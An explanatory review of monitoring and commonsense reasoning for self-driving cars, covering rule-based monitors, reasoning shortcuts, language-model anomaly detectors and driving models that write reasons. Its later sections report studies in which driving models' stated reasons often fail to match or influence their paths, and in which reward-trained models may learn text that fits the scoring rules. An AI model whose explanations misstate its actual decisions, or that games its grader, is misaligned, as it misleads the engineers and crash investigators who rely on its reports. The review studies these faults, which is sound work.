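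Half of the objects in the experiment were wrong, a far higher share than in any car fit to drive. In Gilpin's results, false positives made up 4.8% of all objects and missed errors made up 1.7%. The experiment did not measure error rates for altered and unaltered objects separately, but they can be calculated from these results. If exactly half the objects were altered, ADE wrongly flagged 9.6% of the unaltered objects and caught 96.6% of the errors.

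Now suppose that only one object in 100 is wrong and these two rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 objects, 100 are wrong and ADE catches about 97 of them. It also flags about 950 of the 9,900 sound objects. Only 97 of its 1,047 alarms are real, or about 9%. The same calculation for all three settings gives:

| Setting | Sound objects flagged | Errors caught | Alarms that are real, at one error per 100 objects |
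|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 14.2% | 85.4% | About 6% |
| One part always preferred | 15.8% | 93.6% | About 6% |
| Safety priority | 9.6% | 96.6% | About 9% |

One of Gilpin's sample frames contains 69 labelled objects, so at these rates ADE would raise six or seven false alarms in that frame. A car that braked for each of them would be undriveable.

A car could avoid many false alarms by responding only to alarms that last for several frames or concern objects in its path. Some false alarms would persist, because a pedestrian of unusual size will be the same size in the next frame. With the false alarm rate this high, ADE's output looks more useful for helping an engineer find errors in recorded drives than for deciding whether a car should brake.

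### Choosing between parts without common sense

Other researchers have settled disagreements without everyday facts or a list of priorities. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) monitored Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator. They compared the outputs of its camera, lidar, radar and sensor fusion software in pairs. Three tests per pair, 18 in all, checked whether the two outputs had different numbers of objects, placed the same object more than 2.5 metres apart, or gave it different labels.

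A failed test shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but not which. The pattern of failures helps identify which. If the camera disagrees with all the other parts and they agree with each other, the camera is probably at fault. A statistical model trained on such patterns identified faults with 93.3% accuracy in under a millisecond. A fixed ranking of the parts by reliability, with radar first and the camera last, did almost as well at 92.4%, but raised more false alarms.

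Antonante and colleagues also simulated a deer crossing the road. The radar detected the deer, but the camera missed it. The monitor raised its first alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar both missed it, so their outputs matched and the alarm stopped for a while. ADE would have the same weakness, because its synthesizer can only reason about objects that at least one part has detected.

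Cross-checks like these estimate which part is wrong, but not how much the error matters. Antonante and colleagues planned to add a measure of risk for this reason, and ADE's safety priority is a crude version of one. But ADE uses it to decide what to believe. In the Tempe simulation, ADE accepted the lidar output because it described something dangerous, not because lidar was more likely to be right. It would accept a false lidar detection for the same reason if the object appeared large, near and moving. It would be better to estimate how likely each report is to be true, and then consider separately what would happen if the car ignored it.

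*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) presents a method that predicts what the perception software would output under each possible fault and uses the robot's control inputs to make the faults easier to tell apart.

In *Information Coordination as a Bridge*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used the output of real detectors on nuScenes. Their system matches detections of the same object, then combines the sensors' votes on each property. A sensor's vote counts for more if the sensor measures that property well and has been reliable recently, and if the vote has high confidence and fits the other evidence. The system marks a property as ambiguous if the result is still unclear.

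Voting resolved 91.7% of the conflicts correctly. Systems that used a language model to sort out the conflicting detections resolved under 5%, though the researchers built these comparison systems themselves and used general models with no extra training for the task. Voting also discarded some real objects, and for a car, losing a real pedestrian is worse than listing the same one twice. The final list contained 89.2% of the real objects, while keeping every detection would have retained 92.5%.

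Liu and colleagues' system records which sensors and decisions produced each value, so an engineer can trace its choices through weights and votes. ADE instead gives reasons such as "this object is too tall to be a traffic cone", which are easier to dispute. But the evidence for the voting system is stronger, because that system had to handle disagreements that nobody had deliberately introduced.

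### Who sets the priorities, and whom do they protect?

Gilpin wrote ADE's priorities by hand, and another engineer might choose different ones. She argues that anyone can read the list and remove, reorder or add priorities, which is not true of preferences encoded in a neural network's parameters. She also kept the priorities vague on purpose, to avoid ethical questions about which obstacles a car should hit or spare. She suggests that later versions could learn priorities from passengers' feedback.

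Being able to read the list is an advantage, but the experiments didn't test the ranking. Only passenger safety had working rules, so the experiments never covered the difficult choices, where safety conflicts with comfort or efficiency. Gilpin notes that some manufacturers made their cars ignore objects detected with low confidence because constant stopping and starting was uncomfortable. A car that strictly followed ADE's ranking would avoid every possible threat, however uncomfortable that made the passengers, and with so many false alarms the ride would be terrible.

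Several actions may also be reasonable at once. For these cases, Gilpin proposes simulating the consequences of each action and choosing the least bad. This would help the car decide whether to veer left or right, but she planned it as future work and did not include it in the system she tested.

A more serious objection is that the first three priorities all concern passengers, while the person who died in Tempe was outside the car. ADE's rules protect a pedestrian only if she counts as a threat to the people inside. The simulated pedestrian counted as one after Gilpin lengthened the detected object to include the bicycle. Whether a small child would count depends on where engineers set the limit for "large". Someone lying injured in the road would not count, because they aren't moving.

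Gilpin does mention "passenger (or pedestrian) safety" when introducing the priorities, so she probably did not mean to leave pedestrians off the list. Engineers could add them but would have to decide where they rank, and Gilpin kept the list vague to avoid that kind of ethical question. She compares weighing the safety of people outside the car to the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

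Most cases are easier than that, because braking early usually protects everyone. Passenger safety could share the top of the list with a rule that the car must not be on course to hit any person, whatever their size and whether or not they are moving. The two would conflict only when the car could not satisfy both. In Tempe, braking gently from 107 metres away would have satisfied both.

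## Can written rules correct a neural network's mistakes on the road?

ADE chooses between the reports from a car's parts, so it can't help when none of them is right. The surrounding traffic may still reveal the answer. If several cars are crossing an intersection from the side, a driver can infer that their own light is red even when rain hides it. Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, turned inferences like this into rules that override a neural network. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, tested the rules more widely.

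### Reading a traffic light from other cars

The system starts with several neural networks. One turns images from six cameras into an overhead map of the scene. Another labels what each nearby vehicle is doing, such as turning right or changing lanes. A third uses the front camera image to predict whether a red light requires this car to stop. A clustering program then searches for "collective behaviour", meaning that at least two vehicles close together did the same thing within 20 seconds.

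The rules are written in Prolog, a language in which a programmer states facts and if-then rules and the computer works out what follows. In plain words, the main rules are:

- At an intersection, if the first vehicle at the car's own light has stopped, the light is red.
- At an intersection, if a group of vehicles is driving across and the car is not part of that group, the light is red.
- If a group of vehicles changes lanes in the same place, and nothing known (such as an intersection) accounts for it, there is an undetected obstacle in the lane.

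Suppose the car approaches an intersection in the rain and the third network outputs "no red light". The other networks supply three facts: there is an intersection ahead, three vehicles are moving left across it, and the car is not one of them. The second rule implies from these facts that the light is red. This contradicts the third network's output, so the system replaces it and can print the rule and facts behind the change. The printed explanation justifies the answer "red" but doesn't explain why the network missed the light.

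Gilpin's monitor would not catch this error, because an intersection without a red light is reasonable. Kimbrell and colleagues' rules can catch it because they use evidence from the particular scene, but they also depend on other drivers behaving normally. The researchers argue that a crossing group is too large to be a traffic violation, but two vehicles count as a group. The first rule also gives the wrong answer if the car in front has broken down at a green light.

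### How much did the rules help?

Both papers used recordings from CARLA, the simulator in which Gilpin had reconstructed the Tempe crash, and added bad weather. For two of the recordings, both from the simulated Town 1, Kimbrell reports the accuracy of the rules by themselves: 96.3% with 100 other vehicles and 100% with 200. Those figures cover only the frames where a rule applied. The figures for the network and the combination cover every frame:

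| Recording | Network alone | Network with rules | Always answering "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 100 vehicles | 47.9% | 95.5% | 56% |
| Town 1, 200 vehicles | 76.3% | 83.9% | 24% |
| Town 2, 100 vehicles | 24.5% | 66.7% | 78% |
| Town 2, 200 vehicles | 50.7% | 84.2% | 50% |
| Town 3, 100 vehicles | 40.8% | 55.0% | 56% |
| Town 3, 200 vehicles | 25.7% | 81.3% | 81% |
| Town 4, 100 vehicles | 35.2% | 40.6% | 68% |
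| Town 4, 200 vehicles | 62.7% | 69.3% | 32% |

(The 2026 paper prints 85.5% for the combination in the first row, but the other scores in that row imply 95.5%, the figure in the 2025 paper.)

The rules improved accuracy in all eight recordings, but the network they corrected was very poor. It scored below 50% on a yes-or-no question in five recordings, mostly because it missed red lights. The last column, calculated from the published error rates, shows how a program would score if it ignored the cameras and always answered "red". In three recordings, it would have beaten the network and rules combined. This suggests that the rules partly made up for a faulty detector, and it is not known whether they would improve a good one.

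Neither paper reports the share of frames in which the rules applied. A rule can only correct a frame where it applies, so the gains imply that the rules applied in at least 5% of frames in one Town 4 recording and at least 56% in one Town 3 recording. In the Town 1 recording with 200 vehicles, the rules were never wrong when they applied, so the combination's remaining errors, 16% of all frames, must come from frames where they didn't. The rules about groups would never apply on an empty road. When the researchers scored the rules, they left out the first few frames after a light turned green, because a group takes time to form.

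When a stopped vehicle blocked the lane, the network's accuracy ranged from 23% to 93%, and adding the rules raised it to 100% every time. That result is weaker than it looks, because every frame contained an obstruction and other cars always changed lanes around it. A program that always answered "obstacle" would also have scored 100%, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

Running the rules only when the network is unsure might limit false alarms. Gilpin and Ilievski suggest this in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain* because nobody can write rules for every situation. In their example, a family of geese crosses the road, and it isn't clear whether the existing rule about animals covers them or the car needs a new one.

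Kimbrell and colleagues tried this approach by adding noise to the traffic light network and applying the rules only when its measured uncertainty was high. Accuracy rose from 61–79% to 83–96%. However, they based the threshold on the average uncertainty of the whole recording, which a car would not have during a drive.

They also put animals on the road that were absent from the network's training data. The network alone detected none of them. With the rules, the system detected them in 29% of the relevant frames in one town and 33% in the other. In the missed frames, the network's uncertainty stayed too low to trigger the rules, so this kind of check will not catch errors the network makes with high confidence.

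### Inferring an object that has passed out of sight

The obstacle rule works backwards from cars changing lanes to an obstacle that would explain the lane changes. This is abduction, which means inferring the best explanation for the observations. Unlike in deduction, the conclusion can be false even when all the observations are true, for example if the cars changed lanes to reach an exit.

Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2020), in *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving*, used abduction to keep track of hidden objects. Tracking software has to decide which detection in a new camera frame belongs to which object from earlier frames. When a cyclist disappears behind a van, simple software may drop the cyclist and later treat the same person as someone new. Their system handles each frame in four steps:

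1. A neural network detects the visible objects, and a motion filter predicts where each object already being tracked should now be.
2. The system measures how well each detected box $A$ fits each predicted box $B$, by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover: $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$. A perfect fit scores 1.
3. A logic solver generates the possible ways of matching detections to tracked objects. It has to account for any object left without a detection, for example by inferring that the object left the view, went behind something or was missed by the detector.
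4. The solver picks the combination with the best fit and the fewest unlikely events, such as a track starting or ending for no reason.

In one recording, a car drives behind a bus. At frame 235, the only detection that overlaps the car's predicted box is the bus, with a score of 0.03. The detector may have missed the car, or the car may be hidden. The solver infers that the car is behind the bus because the car's predicted position overlaps it. The system therefore pauses the car's track instead of deleting it. A car emerges at frame 268, and the system resumes the old track.

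The same reasoning can warn of a hidden car. In another scene, a turning car hides a second car at frame 179. The system extends the hidden car's last known motion in a straight line and predicts that it will reappear in front of the self-driving car at frame 202. A planner could use this prediction to slow down early and explain why.

On KITTI, a public collection of recorded street scenes, the software confused one car with another 1,097 times without abduction and 165 times with it. For pedestrians, the number fell from 539 to 115. Overall tracking accuracy rose by four to five percentage points, but only to 50.5% for cars and 32.6% for pedestrians, and false detections increased for both. Speed also limits the method, because the solver took 31 milliseconds per frame with 10 overlapping objects, half a second with 50 and four seconds with 100. One of Gilpin's sample frames from nuScenes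 had 69 objects.

Suchan and colleagues' system could still lose a pedestrian's history, as Uber's software kept doing in Tempe. It allows a detection to join a track only if both have the same type. If the label changed from "vehicle" to "bicycle", the system could not match the new detection to the old track, so it would lose her history. The rule is sensible in general, since cars don't turn into bicycles, but it fails when the label is wrong.

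### Checking recorded data

Speed matters less when engineers check recordings, and a person can review whatever a rule flags. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, published a driving dataset that comes with its own logical rules. They wanted to help researchers build models that learn such rules and always obey them, but the rules can also show how often existing models produce nonsense. Each box around an object carries several labels for what the object is, what it is doing and where it is. The rules exclude combinations that make no sense. One of the examples quoted in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) is that a traffic light cannot turn left:

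$$\neg\,\text{TrafficLight} \lor \neg\,\text{TurnLeft}$$

According to *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023), the researchers verified that all 243 of these rules hold for every box in the dataset. They left out rules that people break, such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings", which Uber's software had come close to assuming.

Six leading models, trained on the data without the rules, made predictions that broke at least one of the 243 rules more than 90% of the time. A single broken rule is enough to count, so the share of wrong labels could be lower, but absurd outputs are common and ordinary training doesn't remove them. Giunchiglia and colleagues also used the rules to build models that performed better and were guaranteed never to break them. The guarantee covers only consistency, so a model could still label a green light as red without breaking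 a rule.

The human labels may be wrong too. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) report that in their experience at a large self-driving development centre, outside suppliers often delivered faulty labels. Their program learns what is normal from existing labels, rather than from hand-written rules, and scores each label by how unusual it is. For instance, a box labelled "car" but shaped like a bus would score as unusual. The program then ranks the labels so that people can check the most unusual ones first, and its ranking was up to twice as precise as those of earlier methods.

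Learning what is normal avoids the gaps and false links that Gilpin found in ConceptNet. But "unusual" is a weaker reason than "impossible", because a real but very rare vehicle would look suspicious, and a mistake that the suppliers made consistently would look normal.

### Rules that guide the planner

Recent work also uses rules earlier, to help choose the car's path. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) describes a system that first turns the car's perceptions into facts, such as an object's type, distance, speed and time to collision. A language model reads these facts and writes three to six rules for the current scene. Each rule suggests an action and a target speed, such as "yield" and "creep".

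A logic solver then combines these suggestions with fixed safety rules. If they conflict, avoiding an emergency comes first, then general caution, then traffic law and efficiency. The solver picks one action and one speed, and a neural network turns that decision into a path using a simple physical model of how a car moves.

On nuScenes, this system's planned paths collided with other road users in 0.07% of the time steps tested, compared with 0.09% for MomAD and 0.08% for SparseDrive, the two earlier planners it builds on. In scenes with turns, the rate was also 0.07%, compared with 0.32% for MomAD. The improvement didn't come from the rules alone. When the researchers added only the rules to MomAD, the paths came closer to those of human drivers, but the collision rate rose slightly, to 0.11%. Adding only the physical model gave the same rate. Only adding both the rules and the model brought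 the rate below MomAD's original, to 0.08% in that comparison.

These tests compare planned paths with recorded traffic, which can't react to the car. In a simulator where the other vehicles did react, the system completed 21.8% of its routes successfully, compared with 18.1% for MomAD.

The language model takes about one second per frame to write the rules, while the solver takes 2.5 milliseconds. In the simulator, Wei and AbdAlmageed therefore updated the rules every 1.5 seconds and ran the solver ten times a second. At 44 mph, the speed of Uber's car, a car travels about 30 metres between rule updates.

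An engineer can trace the solver's decision through the rules, but the planned path may not match that decision, because training encourages the network to follow it without forcing it to. A record that the car decided to yield therefore accurately reports the solver's choice, but not necessarily the car's movement.

### When every rule holds and the explanation is false

All these methods assume that a symbol such as "pedestrian" means what its name suggests. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains why this assumption can be wrong. In the systems it describes, a neural network turns an image into concepts, and fixed rules turn the concepts into a decision. Engineers often train such systems only on the correct decisions, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. The system can then reach the right decisions through the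 wrong concepts, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

Take a car with one rule, that it must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light:

$$\text{pedestrian} \lor \text{red light} \iff \text{stop}$$

Now compare a network that recognises both concepts correctly with one that swaps them:

| What is on the road | Correct network reports | Swapped network reports | Decision of both |
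|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Red light only | Red light | Pedestrian | Stop |
| Both | Both | Both | Stop |
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Go |

The two networks make the same decision in every row, so testing their decisions can't tell them apart. More driving data wouldn't help, because the table already covers every case. But when the swapped network stops for a pedestrian, the system gives a red light as the reason. This explanation correctly identifies the symbol that triggered the stop, even though there was no red light on the road.

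Swapping is only one of many possible shortcuts. Let $g$ be the true description of a scene, $\beta$ the rule that turns a description into a decision, and $\alpha$ the network's way of replacing true descriptions with its own. A shortcut is any $\alpha$, other than the correct one, that leaves every decision in the training data unchanged:

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

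In this example the network has to describe the "go" scene correctly, but it can give each of the three "stop" scenes any of the three "stop" descriptions. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities, 26 of which are shortcuts, provided the network is flexible enough to learn them all.

The mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the network in a self-driving ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if nobody is in the way. When a pedestrian is in the way, the swapped network reports a red light and no pedestrian. The software then follows every rule and still drives the ambulance at the pedestrian.

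This objection applies most strongly to systems trained only on final decisions. Kimbrell and colleagues trained their networks directly on the true state of the lights and the true behaviour of the vehicles, so it applies much less to their work. But direct training needs labels for every concept in the rules, and learning through rules is appealing partly because it avoids the need for those labels.

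### Can engineers prevent shortcuts?

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the decisions. In the worst case, people would have to label examples of every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new yes-or-no concept. Another version needs fewer labels: it uses a few labelled examples of each concept and trains the network to group similar images around them. This works only if the concepts look different enough to form separate groups.

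Engineers can also add a rule. Suppose the network also reports green lights, and a new rule forbids red and green at the same time. When a pedestrian stands in front of a green light, the swapped network reports both colours and breaks the rule. This remedy works only if someone notices the ambiguity and the training images include pedestrians at green lights.

Training on a second task, such as driving an ambulance, can have a similar effect. An ambulance must stop for a pedestrian but may pass a red light, so its correct decisions would separate the two concepts. However, someone has to collect those decisions, and not every second task removes the ambiguity.

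Another method trains the network to rebuild the image from its concepts. This discourages it from merging two different things into one concept, but the network can still consistently swap two concepts, because the information needed to rebuild the image is still there under the wrong names. Rebuilding a busy street scene is also very difficult.

Marconato and colleagues list results for four remedies on a benchmark of real dashcam images: labelling concepts, grouping around labelled examples, working backwards from the correct decision to likely concepts, and encouraging the network to use all its concepts evenly. None removed every shortcut. They list no driving results for adding rules or training on a second task.

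If a shortcut can't be removed, the system can still signal that it may be there. One method trains five to ten versions of the concept network to find different solutions that all lead to correct decisions. The versions agree when only one meaning fits the data, but if "pedestrian" and "red light" are interchangeable, some versions swap them and others don't, so their combined output is uncertain. This doesn't correct either concept, but engineers can have people label the uncertain concepts first, which takes fewer labels than covering all of them.

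## Have language models replaced hand-built common sense?

Gilpin's monitor needed a table of categories, a list of extreme weather and a store of facts that wrongly classed a hamburger as an animal. A language model has already learned most of that everyday knowledge from a huge amount of human writing. Since 2023, researchers have used such models to monitor a car's surroundings and also to drive, with the model writing down a reason before it chooses a path. These models cover far more situations than any hand-built collection of facts. But a driving model's written reason often has little to do with the path it chooses, and rules are still better for questions with exact answers.

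### Asking what could mislead the car

Tesla cars have reacted to unpowered traffic lights riding on the back of a truck, and have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The camera software arguably made no mistake, since those were traffic lights and stop signs. Gilpin's monitor would probably have accepted both scenes too, because trucks can carry things and billboards can show things. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call these cases semantic anomalies, meaning ordinary objects in a combination that confuses the car. Their monitor looks for them twice a second:

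1. An object detector compares the camera image with a long list of objects in context, such as a stop sign "on a billboard", and outputs the ones it finds.
2. Software puts this description into a prompt, which tells a language model to work through the scene and decide whether anything in it could cause unsafe or unexpected driving.
3. The language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, writes out its reasoning and classifies the scene as normal or anomalous.

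The monitor needed no hand-written rule about trucks that carry traffic lights. In the CARLA simulator, it caught 92% of 50 anomalies, which included elephants and aeroplanes in the next lane. It also raised false alarms on 22% of normal observations, or about one every two seconds. In ordinary scenes with working traffic lights, the false-alarm rate was 46%.

Most of these mistakes came from errors in the description. The detector sometimes labeled a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard, and the language model then reasoned correctly from that false description. When the monitor received accurate descriptions, it caught every anomaly and its false alarm rate fell to 8%.

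The scoring was generous because a single alarm at any moment while an anomaly was in view counted as a catch, which favours a monitor that raises alarms often. But a statistical method that flags visually unusual images caught only 48% of the anomalies with almost the same false alarm rate, 21%, so frequent alarms alone don't explain the language model's higher catch rate.

The monitor did not help with ordinary labelling errors. When the car's detector mislabelled or misplaced an object, the monitor raised an alarm only 9% of the time, while a method based on the detector's uncertainty did so 80% of the time. Both also raised false alarms on more than 40% of correct detections. The monitor builds its own description of the scene and never receives the labels the car is using, so it cannot compare the two and would miss an error such as a pedestrian labelled as a mailbox.

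### What does the car do while it waits?

Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor only raises an alarm. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) connected the alarm to a response and dealt with the delay caused by the language model's reasoning. On their test drone, GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason about a scene over a network connection. In that time, Uber's car in Tempe would have travelled about 370 metres, more than three times the distance at which its sensors first detected the pedestrian.

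Their solution splits the job between a fast check and a slow one. The fast check uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Before deployment, software stores an embedding $e_i$ for each scene from normal operation. During operation it computes the embedding $e_t$ of the current scene and finds the closest match. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is

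$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_t \rVert}$$

The score is high when nothing in the store resembles the current scene. The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of normal scenes score below it. With a small language model, the whole check takes about 50 milliseconds.

If the score crosses the threshold, a larger language model assesses whether the strange object matters. Meanwhile, the planner allows only movements that keep every fallback possible. It plans one path to each safe place, and all the paths share the same opening stretch, which lasts at least as long as the language model's longest expected delay. When the answer arrives, the vehicle can still continue normally or take any fallback.

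In 500 simulated drone flights, this planner always reached the landing site that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the delay reached it in 23% of flights, and one that started planning a fallback only after the alarm reached it in 15%.

A false alarm from the fast check does less harm than one that makes a car brake, because it only starts the slow check. In a separate test with flying taxis, GPT-4 selected a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. For cars, Sinha and colleagues tested only detection. The best version caught 95% of anomalies in CARLA with a 5% false alarm rate, but it was given correct lists of the objects in view. A version that computed embeddings directly from images caught 86% at the same false alarm rate.

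The method also assumes that engineers have already identified safe fallbacks. A car in the middle lane of a motorway has fewer of these than a drone, which can hover or land in a field. The language models in both studies are several generations old, so their accuracy and delays don't show what a current model could do.

### Driving models that write down a reason

The delay has since shrunk enough for a language model to help drive the car. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text, and outputs text and a driving path. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA describes one that first writes a short "chain of causation", such as a decision to stop because a pedestrian is on the crosswalk. A second network, the path generator, then produces a path of 64 points covering about six seconds of driving.

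NVIDIA trained the model on driving recordings from 25 countries, including 700,000 video segments labelled with reasons. Learning to write reasons improved the driving. In difficult recorded scenes, the model's planned paths were 12% closer to the human driver's path than those of a version trained on paths alone. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of runs instead of 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error. On a real car in city traffic, the model took 99 milliseconds to turn images into a path.

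NVIDIA (2026) announced a much larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, in June 2026. It has 34 billion parameters, uses up to seven cameras, and can also answer questions about a scene and draw boxes around the objects it mentions. NVIDIA intends to use it partly to train smaller models that fit in a car. On NVIDIA's own driving-reasoning benchmark, it scored 0.433, while OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502.

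One of those smaller models, Alpamayo 2 Edge, followed in November. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), it has 2 billion parameters and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to run on the company's in-car computer. A car at 44 mph travels three to four metres in that time. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA extended the model to farm, construction and mining vehicles and to mobile robots. These are open models that other companies can build on.

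Alpamayo 2 Edge saves time by writing a reason only when the situation seems to need one. This is sensible for driving, but if the model treats a dangerous scene as routine, the car may make its worst mistakes without recording any reason for them.

### Does the stated reason match the path?

NVIDIA used simple rules to measure whether Alpamayo-R1's written reasons match its planned paths. A program converts the planned path into basic actions, such as "slow down" or "steer left", and extracts the intended action from the written reason. The score is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't find a decision in the text.

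The researchers then trained a small version of the model further, using different rewards. Another AI model graded each written reason from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference:

| Training | Grade for the reason | Agreement between reason and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus a reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for good reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
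| Plus rewards for good reasons, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row shows that judging these systems by the quality of their explanations can mislead. Rewarding better reasons improved them, but they described the car's own path less often than before. Rewarding agreement between the reasons and the path fixed this, at least by NVIDIA's measure. However, the same rules supplied both the reward and the score, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to write text that fits the rules.

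NVIDIA's launch post for Alpamayo 2 Super gives separate scores for paths and for reasoning, but no score for agreement between them.

### Does the reason affect the path?

A faithful explanation has to reflect what produced the path, but a model can derive its reason and its path from the same images, so the two can match even if the reason didn't influence the path. In 2023, Gilpin and colleagues studied how well language models explain their own answers. For driving models, the most direct evidence comes from *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), in which Manalu, Wazir and colleagues changed the reason in four models and measured how far the path moved.

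They kept the images the same and replaced the model's own reason with an edited one. If the model had written that it would nudge left around a truck on the right, for example, the edited text might say to nudge right around a truck on the left. Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. These are average shifts along the planned path, in metres:

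| Model | Reason deleted | Reason rewritten with a different decision | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

For ORION, which was tested on a different set of scenes, a reason that called for a different manoeuvre had no more effect than a paraphrase. AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was any text than on the text's meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to meaning, but changing the meaning had only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting its reason made no more difference than rewording it, so the model could evidently plan nearly the same path without a reason, although a wrong reason could pull the path off course.

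Alpamayo's path generator can produce a path without relying on the written reason. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the generator has access to everything the language model has computed, including its processing of the images as well as the written reason.

A weak response to a false reason is not necessarily bad for safety. If the cameras show a pedestrian but the stated reason is that the road is clear, the car should rely on the cameras. But then the stated reason doesn't control the driving, so an investigator who reads it after a crash can't assume that it gives the cause.

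DriveBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested whether driving explanations change when the image is degraded or missing. Manalu and colleagues made a smaller change. They digitally removed the one object named as the reason in the model's explanation, along with its shadow and reflections. In all the scenes they checked, the explanation no longer mentioned the missing object. This is encouraging because it shows that the text depends on what is in the picture. However, the planned path didn't always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text switched from nudging right to nudging left, while the path stayed about the same.

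Finally, they took unedited outputs in which the model said it would go left or right, and checked on which side the path ended:

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first set of scenes | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, second set of scenes | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% |

Both Alpamayo models did about as well as chance. NVIDIA's agreement score of 0.85 doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because it came from a different version of the model and covered every kind of scene, including those where the car stays in its lane. Manalu and colleagues' measure may also be too harsh. It uses only the path's end point, so a slight nudge to the left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction.

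A test of faithfulness needs to measure both whether the stated reason matches the path and whether changing the reason changes the path. AutoVLA's path nearly always went to the stated side, but rewriting the reason barely changed it. Both outputs may follow the route instruction that the model receives, such as "turn left". Alpamayo-1.5's text had more influence on the path but didn't reliably describe it.

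### How do the two kinds of common sense compare?

Language models clearly cover more situations than hand-built knowledge bases. Gaps and bad links in ConceptNet limited Gilpin's monitor, while Elhafsi and colleagues' language-model monitor handled elephants and cargo that nobody had listed as dangers. But a monitor with such broad knowledge can flag almost anything as suspicious. For example, an innocuous building by the road caused one false alarm.

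The gap in speed has narrowed. Wei and AbdAlmageed's language model took about a second to write its rules, while Alpamayo 2 Edge plans a whole path in under a fifth of a second. However, Alpamayo 2 Edge is a small model and often skips the reasoning.

Hand-built knowledge is still much easier to correct. A language model may output text that shows its mistake, as Gilpin's monitor did with the hamburger, but it has no single entry that an engineer can delete. The engineer can reword the prompt or retrain the model, but either could change its answers to unrelated scenes. Correcting the text may not fix the error if the text didn't determine the model's output.

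Rules also always give the same verdict on the same facts, whereas language models usually choose their words partly at random. In two experiments in *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the same language model answered the same comparison questions by the same method, but its accuracy was 76.21% in one and 74.08% in the other. The researchers suggest that random variation between runs may be the reason. A two-point difference hardly matters in an average, but an engineer trying to reproduce one bad decision needs the system to give the same answer each time.

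### Letting rules answer first

Wang and colleagues' system, published in September 2026, sends each question to whichever method suits it. It stores a driving scene as a graph, with objects as nodes and relations such as "in front of" as links. Each object has one permanent node and a separate node for its state in each frame, so a car that appears in 40 frames counts as one car.

A program with fixed rules first tries to answer each question. For "How many moving cars are behind the bus?", it would find the bus, select the moving cars behind it and count them. If the program doesn't recognise the type of question, or if several answers are possible, the system instead retrieves the relevant facts from the graph and passes them to a language model.

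The researchers tested this on 5,916 questions about ten nuScenes scenes, the same small version of the dataset that Gilpin used for ADE. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini as the language model, the accuracy was:

| Type of question | Rules alone | Language model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an object exists | 76.22% | 84.33% | 88.80% |
| How many there are | 51.40% | 65.45% | 75.65% |
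| What an object is | 43.21% | 61.77% | 69.88% |
| What an object is doing | 65.76% | 86.30% | 93.26% |
| Comparisons | 65.57% | 76.21% | 74.08% |
| All questions | 61.43% | 75.15% | 80.63% |

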